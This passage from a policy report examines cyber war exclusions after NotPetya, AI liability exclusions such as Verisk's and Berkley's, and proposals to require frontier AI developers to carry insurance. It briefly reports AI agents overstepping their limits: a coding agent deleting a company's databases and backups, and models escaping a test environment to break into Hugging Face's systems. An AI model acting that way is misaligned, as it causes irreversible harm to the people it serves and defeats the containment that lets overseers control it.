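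Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance* recounts that the United States, Britain and several allies had also publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. But the appeals court held that the exclusion didn't apply to an attack on a civilian software company, whoever was behind it.

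Some insurance lawyers think the courts got this wrong. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* argues that the trial judge read the word "traditional" into an exclusion that didn't contain it, and ignored the meaning of "hostile". The exclusion's phrase "in time of peace" gives this argument some force, because it shows the exclusion could apply without a war. But the exclusion could still have required military action, since armies sometimes attack in peacetime.

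The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal in July 2023. The insurers settled with Merck on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential. The court dismissed the case later that month, six and a half years after the attack.

### What Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude

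Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance under common rules. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run the syndicates, published four model exclusions for standalone cyber policies. Insurers could ignore them. On 16 August 2022 Lloyd's itself made some form of exclusion compulsory, as Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains. From 31 March 2023, each standalone cyber policy had to meet these requirements when it began or came up for renewal:

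- exclude losses from war, unless the policy already did so elsewhere
- exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities
- make clear whether the exclusion applies to computers outside the affected state
- set out a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state
- define the key terms

Lloyd's was asking syndicates to exclude only some hacking by governments. Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon told The Record that most insurers didn't intend to exclude an attack like North Korea's on Sony in 2014, which hurt one company but didn't stop a country from functioning.

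The Lloyd's Market Association's model clauses offer several degrees of exclusion. The broadest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes every cyber operation by a state. No. 3 excludes an operation only if it is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or if it turns a state into an "impacted state". No. 4 does the same but keeps some cover for computers outside the impacted state.

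A state is "impacted" if the attack has "a major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or electricity. The clause doesn't specify how many people must lose the service or for how long. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) asks whether the exclusion would still apply if a state restored its security quickly, a question no court has answered.

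NotPetya shows how much the choice of clause matters. If Merck had held a cyber policy with clause No. 4, and the attack had made Ukraine an impacted state, the insurer could have refused to pay for Merck's computers in Ukraine but not for those in New Jersey. Under clause No. 3, it could have refused to pay for both.

But the exception in No. 4 doesn't apply to attacks that are part of a war. If a court had found that NotPetya was part of an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the insurer could have refused the New Jersey losses too. Dunn, a specialist, thought a company's American and British losses would be covered if Russia attacked it in wartime Ukraine. The text of No. 4 suggests they wouldn't be if the attack was part of the war. Other wordings did cover such losses, but Lloyd's banned those wordings from January 2025 unless an insurer sold the cover separately.

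### Who decides that a government was responsible

The first model clauses relied heavily on official statements, and the revised versions of January 2023 relied on them less.

| Wording | Whose statement counts | What happens while governments are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Model clause No. 2, November 2021 | Mainly the government of the country where the affected computers are | The insurer may draw a reasonable inference and pays nothing meanwhile; if the government takes too long, the insurer must prove its case from other evidence |
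| Model clause No. 4, January 2023 | No one's in particular; both sides consider any "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include that government's statement | The insurer must still prove its case, and the clause does not suspend payment |
| Munich Re's clause | The affected country's government, among other evidence | If it delays or can't decide, the insurer must prove its case from other evidence |

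Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, a policyholder would not be paid while it waited for its government to name the attacker. That could take months, and a company whose computers had just been wiped might have needed money within days. NotPetya's victims would have waited about eight months. The 2023 wording dropped the pause in payments. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) also requires the insurer to prove that the exclusion applies if the government is slow, although Munich Re is one of the largest cyber insurers and supported the Lloyd's exclusions. Simmons & Simmons expect that insurers may in practice pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest.

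None of these clauses specifies how certain an attribution must be. An English or American court would normally ask whether a state was more likely than not responsible. Government statements are awkward evidence because they seldom include the intelligence behind them. Lawfare notes that, partly for this reason, Microsoft proposed an independent panel of attribution experts in 2016. Governments may also decline, for diplomatic reasons, to say who carried out an attack.

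Insurers can also write their own wording. *Attribution* (2026), by the insurance broker Ryan Specialty, divides the policies on sale into three groups. Some name the authorities whose findings count, such as the FBI or the intelligence agencies of the G7 countries. Others let the insurer decide whether an attack was state-backed. The rest define a state-backed attack without specifying who identifies one.

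An attack in March 2026 showed how these policies could produce different results. A group called Handala wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, and described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on Iran. The US Justice Department said in court filings that Iran's intelligence ministry had carried it out, but by July neither the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, nor the G7 had formally attributed the attack. An insurer with discretion could have relied on the court filings, but one whose policy required a statement from CISA could not. Insurers may not have had to make this decision, because Stryker insured itself, according to DCOD's *Cyberassurance : les conflits de 2026 durcissent les clauses de guerre* (2026), a blog post based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

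A war exclusion can apply even when nobody knows who the attacker was. In 2026 an English court considered a €580 million claim for the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Mondaq's *Nord Stream Ruling Broadens The Reach Of War Exclusions* reports that the insurers won because the war in Ukraine was a significant cause of the damage, although the court could not be sure who had done it. The case concerned explosives and a broadly worded exclusion, but an insurer might use the same argument after a wartime cyberattack to avoid having to prove who was responsible.

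### Why one shared event is so expensive to insure

Insurers excluded these attacks because of correlated loss. Suppose that an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each of which pays $1 million after an attack, and that each customer has a 1% chance of an attack in any year. On average the insurer will pay:

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the attacks are independent, the total will usually stay close to that average. The insurer can expect no more than 19 claims in at least 199 years out of 200, so $19 million would meet that standard, which European solvency rules also use.

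Now suppose all 1,000 customers run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that hits them all. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

| | Independent attacks | One shared attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | $19 million | $1 billion |
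| Premium per policy | $10,900 | $109,000 |

In this calculation, premiums cover the average loss plus a 10% annual return to the investors who put up the rest of the money. Few companies would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so an insurer is likely to exclude the shared attack and sell the rest of the cover cheaply.

Real cyber risk lies between these two extremes. A property insurer can limit its exposure by not insuring too many buildings in one region. Dunn points out that this doesn't work for cyber insurance, because businesses everywhere use Windows and the same few cloud companies.

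But a criminal could cause the same correlated loss as a government, and the Lloyd's requirement doesn't cover criminals acting alone. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), an instruction from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, accepts that systemic risk doesn't come only from states and that not all state-backed attacks pose it. Lloyd's singled out states because they may want to disrupt an entire country. The attacker's identity is therefore a rough proxy for the size of the loss, much as training compute is a rough proxy for the danger of an AI model.

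### What happened to cover and prices

Insurers were slow to adopt the first model clauses. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* quotes a warning that clause No. 4 would cause the most hesitation because it was the most complex. By May 2024, Lloyd's had sorted the wordings in use into seven types. From July, it barred its syndicates from selling policies without a compliant clause. It also required them to report twice a year which types they were using. Turk said the market had made "considerable progress" but gave no figures.

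It is harder to judge how widely insurers outside Lloyd's have adopted its clauses. *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*, by another broker, Brown & Brown, calls the clauses widely accepted. Simmons & Simmons found in March 2026 that many insurers outside Lloyd's still used wording close to a standard exclusion from before the Second World War. Those insurers could lose in court as Merck's did, at least in New Jersey, though Simmons & Simmons thinks an English court might decide differently.

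The new clauses had not been tested in court by 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Insurance issues arising from the conflict in Iran*. The war with Iran might have led to a court case over them, but S&P Global found no public reports of large insured cyber losses from the war in its first weeks.

The exclusions did not lead to lasting price rises. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports that US cyber insurance prices fell for an eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, although claims had risen 20% the year before. This is consistent with the example above, which implies that cover gets cheaper once insurers exclude the worst correlated losses. But prices had jumped in 2021 because of ransomware, and competition could explain much of the later fall.

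Some insurers have begun to sell the excluded cover separately, as Lloyd's had asked. Canopius, for example, now offers explicit cover for state-backed attacks that are part of a war or that seriously disrupt a country, according to Insurance Age's *Canopius launches cyber war product to cover against state-sponsored attacks*. Selling this cover separately lets an insurer charge for the risk and limit how much it takes on, but it doesn't provide enough money to pay for a national catastrophe.

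That has led to repeated proposals for a government backstop, in which the state would pay part of the losses above a certain size. The United States already has one for terrorism, which applies once the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that a catastrophic cyberattack might not qualify and urged officials to assess whether a separate scheme was needed. The Treasury asked for public comments that autumn, and the government promised to explore the idea in its national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. No dedicated federal scheme appears to have followed.

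Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has since made a case for a government backstop. With the London School of Economics, it concluded in September 2026 that private companies cannot carry "extreme cyber accumulation", its term for very large correlated losses, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Swiss Re*. Swiss Re would benefit if governments took the worst losses, though the arithmetic of correlated loss supports its conclusion. The usual objection is that companies and insurers would take less care if taxpayers paid for disasters. A government could address this by requiring minimum security standards. It would still need to decide which attacks qualified, so a backstop could move the dispute over attribution from the courts to a government department.

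### What carries over to AI

If only one insurer had excluded state-backed attacks, it would have risked losing customers to competitors. Amazon would have faced the same risk if it alone had stopped selling Fable 5. Lloyd's solved this problem for its syndicates by giving them all the same deadline to adopt the exclusion. No private body can impose a common rule on cloud providers and chipmakers, so they would probably need a government to do it.

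Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude these attacks so that they would stay solvent. The exclusions moved losses from insurers to victims, and there is no sign that they prevented any attacks. Handala attacked Stryker three years after the rule took effect. An uninsured company has more reason to improve its security, but it has limited ability to stop a foreign intelligence service. Some insurers have started to exclude catastrophic AI losses, which could likewise protect them without making any AI project safer.

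Insurers' old exclusion failed in court because its plain wording didn't cover a cyberattack on a civilian company. The replacements name cyber operations explicitly, specify what evidence counts and leave the burden of proof on the insurer. A cloud contract could similarly name the testing laboratories whose findings count as evidence that an AI is dangerous, specify how serious a finding must be, and settle whether the customer keeps its machines during a dispute. Musk's claimed right to reclaim compute from an AI company that harms humanity includes none of these terms.

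The evidence would be different, however, because a cloud provider would have to judge what a model might do in future. An insurer has to establish who caused a loss that has already happened, and investigators can examine the damaged computers. Intelligence agencies also have years of practice in identifying hackers, whereas there is much less agreement on how to show that a model is dangerous.

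A provider's mistakes would also be harder to put right than an insurer's. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, a court can order it to pay years later, with interest. But if a provider fails to prevent a catastrophe, the harm can't be undone, and if it acts on a false alarm, a court may struggle to compensate the developer for months of lost work.

In another respect, the comparison may understate insurers' influence. Merck's insurers couldn't influence Russia by withdrawing cover, because Russia wasn't their customer. An AI developer would be the policyholder, so an insurer could offer cover on condition that the developer changed how it builds its models. This would work only if the developer needed the cover.

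## Insurers' exclusions for AI losses

Many American insurers have prepared to drop AI losses from ordinary business policies rather than offer AI cover with safety conditions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes much of the standard wording in US policies, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, and it isn't yet known how many policies contain them.

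### The Verisk and Berkley wordings

General liability insurance pays when outsiders make claims against a business. In the standard policy, Coverage A deals with bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B deals with "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some breaches of privacy. Some businesses also insure their products and finished work under a separate form. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own summary of the exclusions:

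| Form | Insurance it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

An insurer worried mainly about defamatory chatbots could therefore choose CG 40 48 and go on covering injuries.

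The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses" such as text, images or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers chatbots and coding agents. It is less clear whether it covers a program that only gives each bank transaction a fraud score, though an insurer might call the score a response.

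The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broader than "caused by" would. Many American courts read them as requiring only some causal link, whereas "caused by" suggests that AI must be the direct or main cause. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to draft maintenance instructions, checks them carelessly and passes them on, and a machine that is badly maintained as a result injures a visitor. The engineer's carelessness may be the direct cause, but the injury still arose out of the chatbot's draft.

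The injured visitor's claim might still succeed, because courts read exclusions narrowly, as they did in Merck's dispute with its insurers. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises companies to rely on that rule in disputes, and to try to get "arising out of" deleted before they sign. As of July 2026, there was no leading court decision on how to read the AI exclusions.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". It is for policies that cover directors sued over how they run a company, professionals sued over mistakes in their work, and people who manage benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising out of any "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its definition of AI includes systems that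 produce predictions or recommendations, so it would cover the fraud score. A company could even lose cover for claims that it failed to notice that somebody else's message was AI-generated.

Berkley's wording could also affect a supplier that receives a safety warning. The wording excludes claims over a breach of duty in the "containment" of AI, and claims based on any demand that the company assess or respond to AI risks. If shareholders sued a cloud provider's directors for ignoring evidence about a customer's model, an insurer with this clause could refuse to pay. It could probably also refuse if the directors were sued for cutting the customer off.

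### One claim under several policies

Suppose a software company runs an AI agent that manages a customer's cold-storage warehouse. The customer gives the agent a valid login. The agent makes a mistake, deletes stock records that cost $2 million to rebuild, and wrecks refrigeration equipment worth $1 million. The customer claims $3 million from the software company. With typical wording and no other relevant exclusion, the result would be roughly this:

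| Software company's policy | Equipment, $1 million | Records, $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| General liability without an AI form | Probably pays | Probably doesn't pay |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Probably pays | Probably doesn't pay |
| Cyber | Usually excludes physical damage | Uncertain |
| Technology errors and omissions | Usually excludes physical damage | Probably pays, unless it has an AI exclusion |

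The standard general liability policy covers damage to tangible property, and under ISO's wording, electronic data isn't tangible property. CG 40 47 would therefore remove $1 million of the company's cover. The policy never covered the other $2 million. CG 35 08 would matter only if the company had insured its products or completed work separately.

A cyber policy may not pay, because insurers wrote it mainly for intruders and this agent was using a login that the customer had given it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Nobody had attacked the company, so a cyber policy might not have applied. Even a policy that covers AI may cap the payment. The magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy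 that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. With that cap, the software company would have to pay $1.5 million for the records itself.

Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in technology services, fits the deleted records best. But Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that some insurers now exclude AI outputs from these policies too. A company can therefore hold several policies that each leave out a different part of the same loss.

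Coverage changes again if an agent breaks into a stranger's computers. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they escaped their test environment during a hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A victim's own cyber policy would probably treat such a break-in as unauthorised access. It is harder to predict how the policy of the company running the agent would respond. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* says that insurers didn't draft current wordings with fully autonomous systems in mind. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that security chiefs have been told to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

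CSIS cites a July 2026 estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it lies in policies that neither mention nor price it. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Verisk confirmed the same month that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

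### How far the exclusions have spread

Most American insurers must file a new exclusion with state regulators before they use it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. One insurer may file in many states and through several subsidiaries, so this total doesn't show how many insurers filed them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and 60 insurers filing one form each in 40 states would produce 2,400 filings.

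The count also leaves out some exclusions, because surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks, generally don't need regulators to approve their policy wording. Big I notes that some of these insurers were already excluding AI before Verisk's forms took effect.

The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, a figure that has been widely repeated. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relays the report, lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most requests.

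Others repeated the figure without its context. CSIS applies it in one place to subsidiaries of large insurers and elsewhere to insurers' requests in general. By July, LaPorte (2026), the marketing chief of a security company, had repeated it without a source in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* and added that insurers in all 50 states had won approval. At about the same time, the review that Bloomberg Law cites found general liability filings in only 49 states.

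Even an accurate approval rate shows only that regulators seldom object, not how many insurers use the exclusions. AIG got permission to use an AI exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher says in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, but the article gives no numbers. A business that renewed a one-year policy in December 2025 might not see the new forms until December 2026.

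George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells AI cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere. It also collected the data behind another popular figure, a 978% rise in AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, which Insurance Journal credits to Gallagher. Both figures may be right, but Testudo gains if businesses believe them.

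Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad AI exclusions could make policies less attractive now that almost every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk and charge more for it.

### The AI cover on sale

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, mostly from public material such as product pages and regulatory filings, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found no public position on 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they classified 243 (53%) as expressly covered, 127 (28%) as silent or unclear, and 91 (20%) as excluded.

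The 53% figure depends heavily on what the researchers chose to include, because 14 of the 26 items (54%) were AI products. A small specialist policy also counts as much as standard wording that any American insurer can adopt. Leung and colleagues treated a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they describe their count as an upper limit. The figure therefore doesn't mean that insurance covers half of all AI risk.

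A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, shows much less coverage. It compares 14 AI risks with eight main types of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, CSIS reports. Some of those policies were probably never meant to cover the risk in question. The two results are compatible because specialists sell cover that ordinary policies lack.

Leung and colleagues judged that Berkley's exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats they examined, while Verisk's general liability forms remove cover for only three. They counted only threats that the published Verisk wording directly captured, and they warn that the phrase "arising out of" could make the exclusions apply much more broadly. They also found no product that covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and harms many insured companies at once.

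A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven insurance products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may find drift easier to cover because they can measure a model's accuracy. Slow declines in accuracy seldom make the news, so the incident data probably undercounts them.

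The policies on sale are small for a frontier developer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* gives Munich Re's highest limit as $50 million. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a new policy from the insurer Cowbell.

| Seller | Main cover | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised | Up to $50 million |
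| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; tied to an audit |
| Armilla | Model errors and false outputs | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Claims over AI outputs, including injury and copyright | At launch, not for AI developers |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Agents that exceed their authority or leak data | Small and medium US businesses |

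Some policies narrow this cover further by applying only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, Bloomberg Law reports. A black-box exclusion could rule out most products built on large language models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, the insurer QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act but caps that cover at 2.5% of the policy limit, which is $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

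Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, as a serious fault in a popular model might. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI company's mistake. Concern about this kind of correlated loss also led insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover their own risks

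Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or "expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies word such warnings broadly so that shareholders can't later accuse them of hiding a risk. But people who sell insurance also say there is too little cover available. Lewin-Smith told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

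In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay, partly from its own funds, to settle a copyright case. OpenAI may have bought more cover since. The press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus don't include the amount of its AI cover. Both companies also have ordinary business insurance, which may still cover some AI claims.

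OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν» απέναντι σε νομικούς κινδύνους*, which relays the same *Financial Times* report. CSIS says Anthropic explored this too, but the Liberal.gr article mentions only OpenAI.

A captive insurer would give OpenAI an organised way to set money aside, but it would be a weak check on safety because the subsidiary would be risking OpenAI's money and following OpenAI's orders. No independent party would have to agree to the risk unless the captive bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An outside reinsurer could then set conditions.

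Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $3 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. If the CG 40 47 exclusion applied to the loss, the customer might have to bear the remaining $2.8 million. The big developers make an exception for some copyright claims, which they promise to cover. The cap doesn't bind injured third parties, who can still sue OpenAI directly.

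### Whether exclusions constrain developers

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in the United States. It gives the example of 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and exports fell sharply. The cutoff worked because nearly all major oil ports required the insurance. But no general rule in the United States requires a developer to have insurance before it trains or releases a model, although some researchers have proposed one.

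Exclusions could still slow the use of AI. A hospital might reject an AI product if its own insurer wouldn't cover the product's mistakes, and a supplier might avoid AI if its customers demanded proof of cover. If enough businesses did this, developers would earn less and have less to spend on compute. This constraint would act slowly and would reduce sales of harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

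Insurers' exclusions have had little visible effect on Anthropic's revenue so far. IT Masters Mag reports that it rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Verisk's exclusion forms were available throughout those six months, but many policies hadn't yet come up for renewal, so the effect may come later.

Exclusions for AI losses don't stop a training run, because they matter only when someone makes a claim, and a run usually injures nobody while it is under way. Even if an insurer cancelled all of a developer's cover, the developer could keep training unless a lender, landlord or cloud provider had made insurance a condition of its contract.

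Insurers also didn't base these exclusions on a finding that a particular model was dangerous. CG 40 47 applies equally to Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and to Mythos 5. AIG explained its exclusion by calling generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" that would probably lead to more claims. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks at all. Most AI lawsuits so far concern much more ordinary harms than a catastrophe, and RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were concentrated on intellectual property.

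Safety precautions can make a model harder to insure. Gallagher Re, Gallagher's reinsurance arm, concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers had restricted access to some of them. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, which left most underwriters without access to it.

An insurer that has excluded AI losses has little financial reason to read a warning about them. If a testing laboratory sent it evidence that a customer's model could help someone build a weapon, the CG 40 47 exclusion would protect it from most of the resulting injury claims. An insurer that sells AI cover has more reason to pay attention, and could demand changes before renewing the policy or refuse to renew. But it could withhold at most $50 million of cover, which would give it little influence over a company as rich as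 Anthropic.

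## Proposals to make AI developers carry insurance

An insurer would have far more power over a developer as rich as Anthropic if the law made insurance a condition of operating, because a developer that lost its cover would have to stop.

The insurer would inspect the developer's safety work before selling it a policy. It could then set conditions, such as outside testing before each release, and charge more when the risk was greater. If the developer broke the conditions, or new evidence showed that the risk was too high, the insurer could cancel the policy or refuse to renew it. A testing laboratory could report worrying results to the insurer, which would have a reason to read them because it would pay for the harm. The law would still have to specify how fast an insurer could cancel and who would make an uninsured developer stop. If insurers could act only at an annual renewal, a developer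 might finish a training run before then.

Insurance also probably won't work unless developers are liable for the harm, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so if the developer owes nothing, the insurer loses nothing by ignoring the danger.

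### Losses larger than the company

Suppose that a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average cost to society is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the developer can pay only $100 billion, it goes bankrupt at that point, and its own average cost is:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A developer that considered only its own money would spend at most $100 million a year to remove the risk. It would reject a $300 million precaution even though it would save society $1 billion a year on average. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the damage exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

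Insurance helps by turning part of a possible future loss into a premium that the developer pays now. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is small next to a $1 trillion loss. If that cover began where the developer's own $100 billion ran out, the combined average cost to the developer and its insurer would rise only from $100 million to $120 million a year. Covering everything beyond the developer's $100 billion would take a $900 billion policy. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to support every other policy they sell.

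Insurance makes a much bigger difference for a small laboratory. If the laboratory had $1 billion in assets, its average cost would be $1 million a year, and $20 billion of insurance would raise the combined average cost to the laboratory and its insurer to $21 million.

### When an insurer would make a developer safer

Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law that made people buy it. He says AIUC didn't fund the paper. Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist also disclose links to safety organisations in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC. Dattani sits on the board of METR, which tests AI, and Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

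Trout had earlier treated frontier developers' limited assets as the main reason to insure them, and was surprised to conclude that other problems mattered more. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could clearly survive a $20 billion claim, while many start-ups couldn't. He was unsure about Anthropic, which has since become far richer. He also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in the bank.

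Trout gives more weight to four other problems:

- Developers are racing for market share, so they favour research that improves their products soon.
- Safety research costs a lot upfront, and rivals can use the results for free.
- One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, and the developer most willing to take a risk may be the one that has underestimated it most.

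An insurer isn't competing to build AI, and it usually charges more when it is uncertain about a risk. An insurer that covered several developers could also pay for safety research that helped them all. Liability alone does little to get such research funded, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in a post.

But insurance can make customers more careless, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of it in car insurance. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout argues that whether they do depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

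Frontier developers suit insurers as customers because they are few and each would need a large policy. Insurers seldom inspect small businesses closely, but people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

Very large losses encourage an insurer to study a danger in advance, since it can't afford to learn from claims. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but had weak or harmful effects on routine pollution. AI risk is less suitable for insurers to control, however, because AI changes quickly and they have trouble controlling deliberate misuse. Insurers also need clear rules on who is liable for what. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it wasn't careless. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to win lawsuits than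 to prevent accidents. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer might even oppose better safety practices, because courts would then expect them of all its customers.

Trout thinks the best insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own. Because members would pay for one another's accidents, they would have a reason to watch one another. He also prefers a single specialised insurer to several competing ones, which might cut prices to win customers and would share the benefits of any safety research they funded with their rivals.

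These conditions lead Trout to reject one kind of compulsory cover and recommend another:

| | Version he rejects | Version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, including biological attacks and infrastructure failure |
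| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't control alone |

Insurers would probably not sell the recommended policy voluntarily. Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but thinks the market would fail well before cover reached $2 billion. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if they don't.

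If the annual premium on a $2 billion policy were 10% of its limit, the developer would pay $200 million a year. Anthropic earned that in just over two days in the first half of 2026. If the chance of a disaster were 0.1% a year, the insurer's average annual loss would be only $2 million, so most of the premium would cover the insurer's uncertainty about the risk. Unless the insurer could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one, the premium would act more as a charge for running an unfamiliar risk than as a reward for safety.

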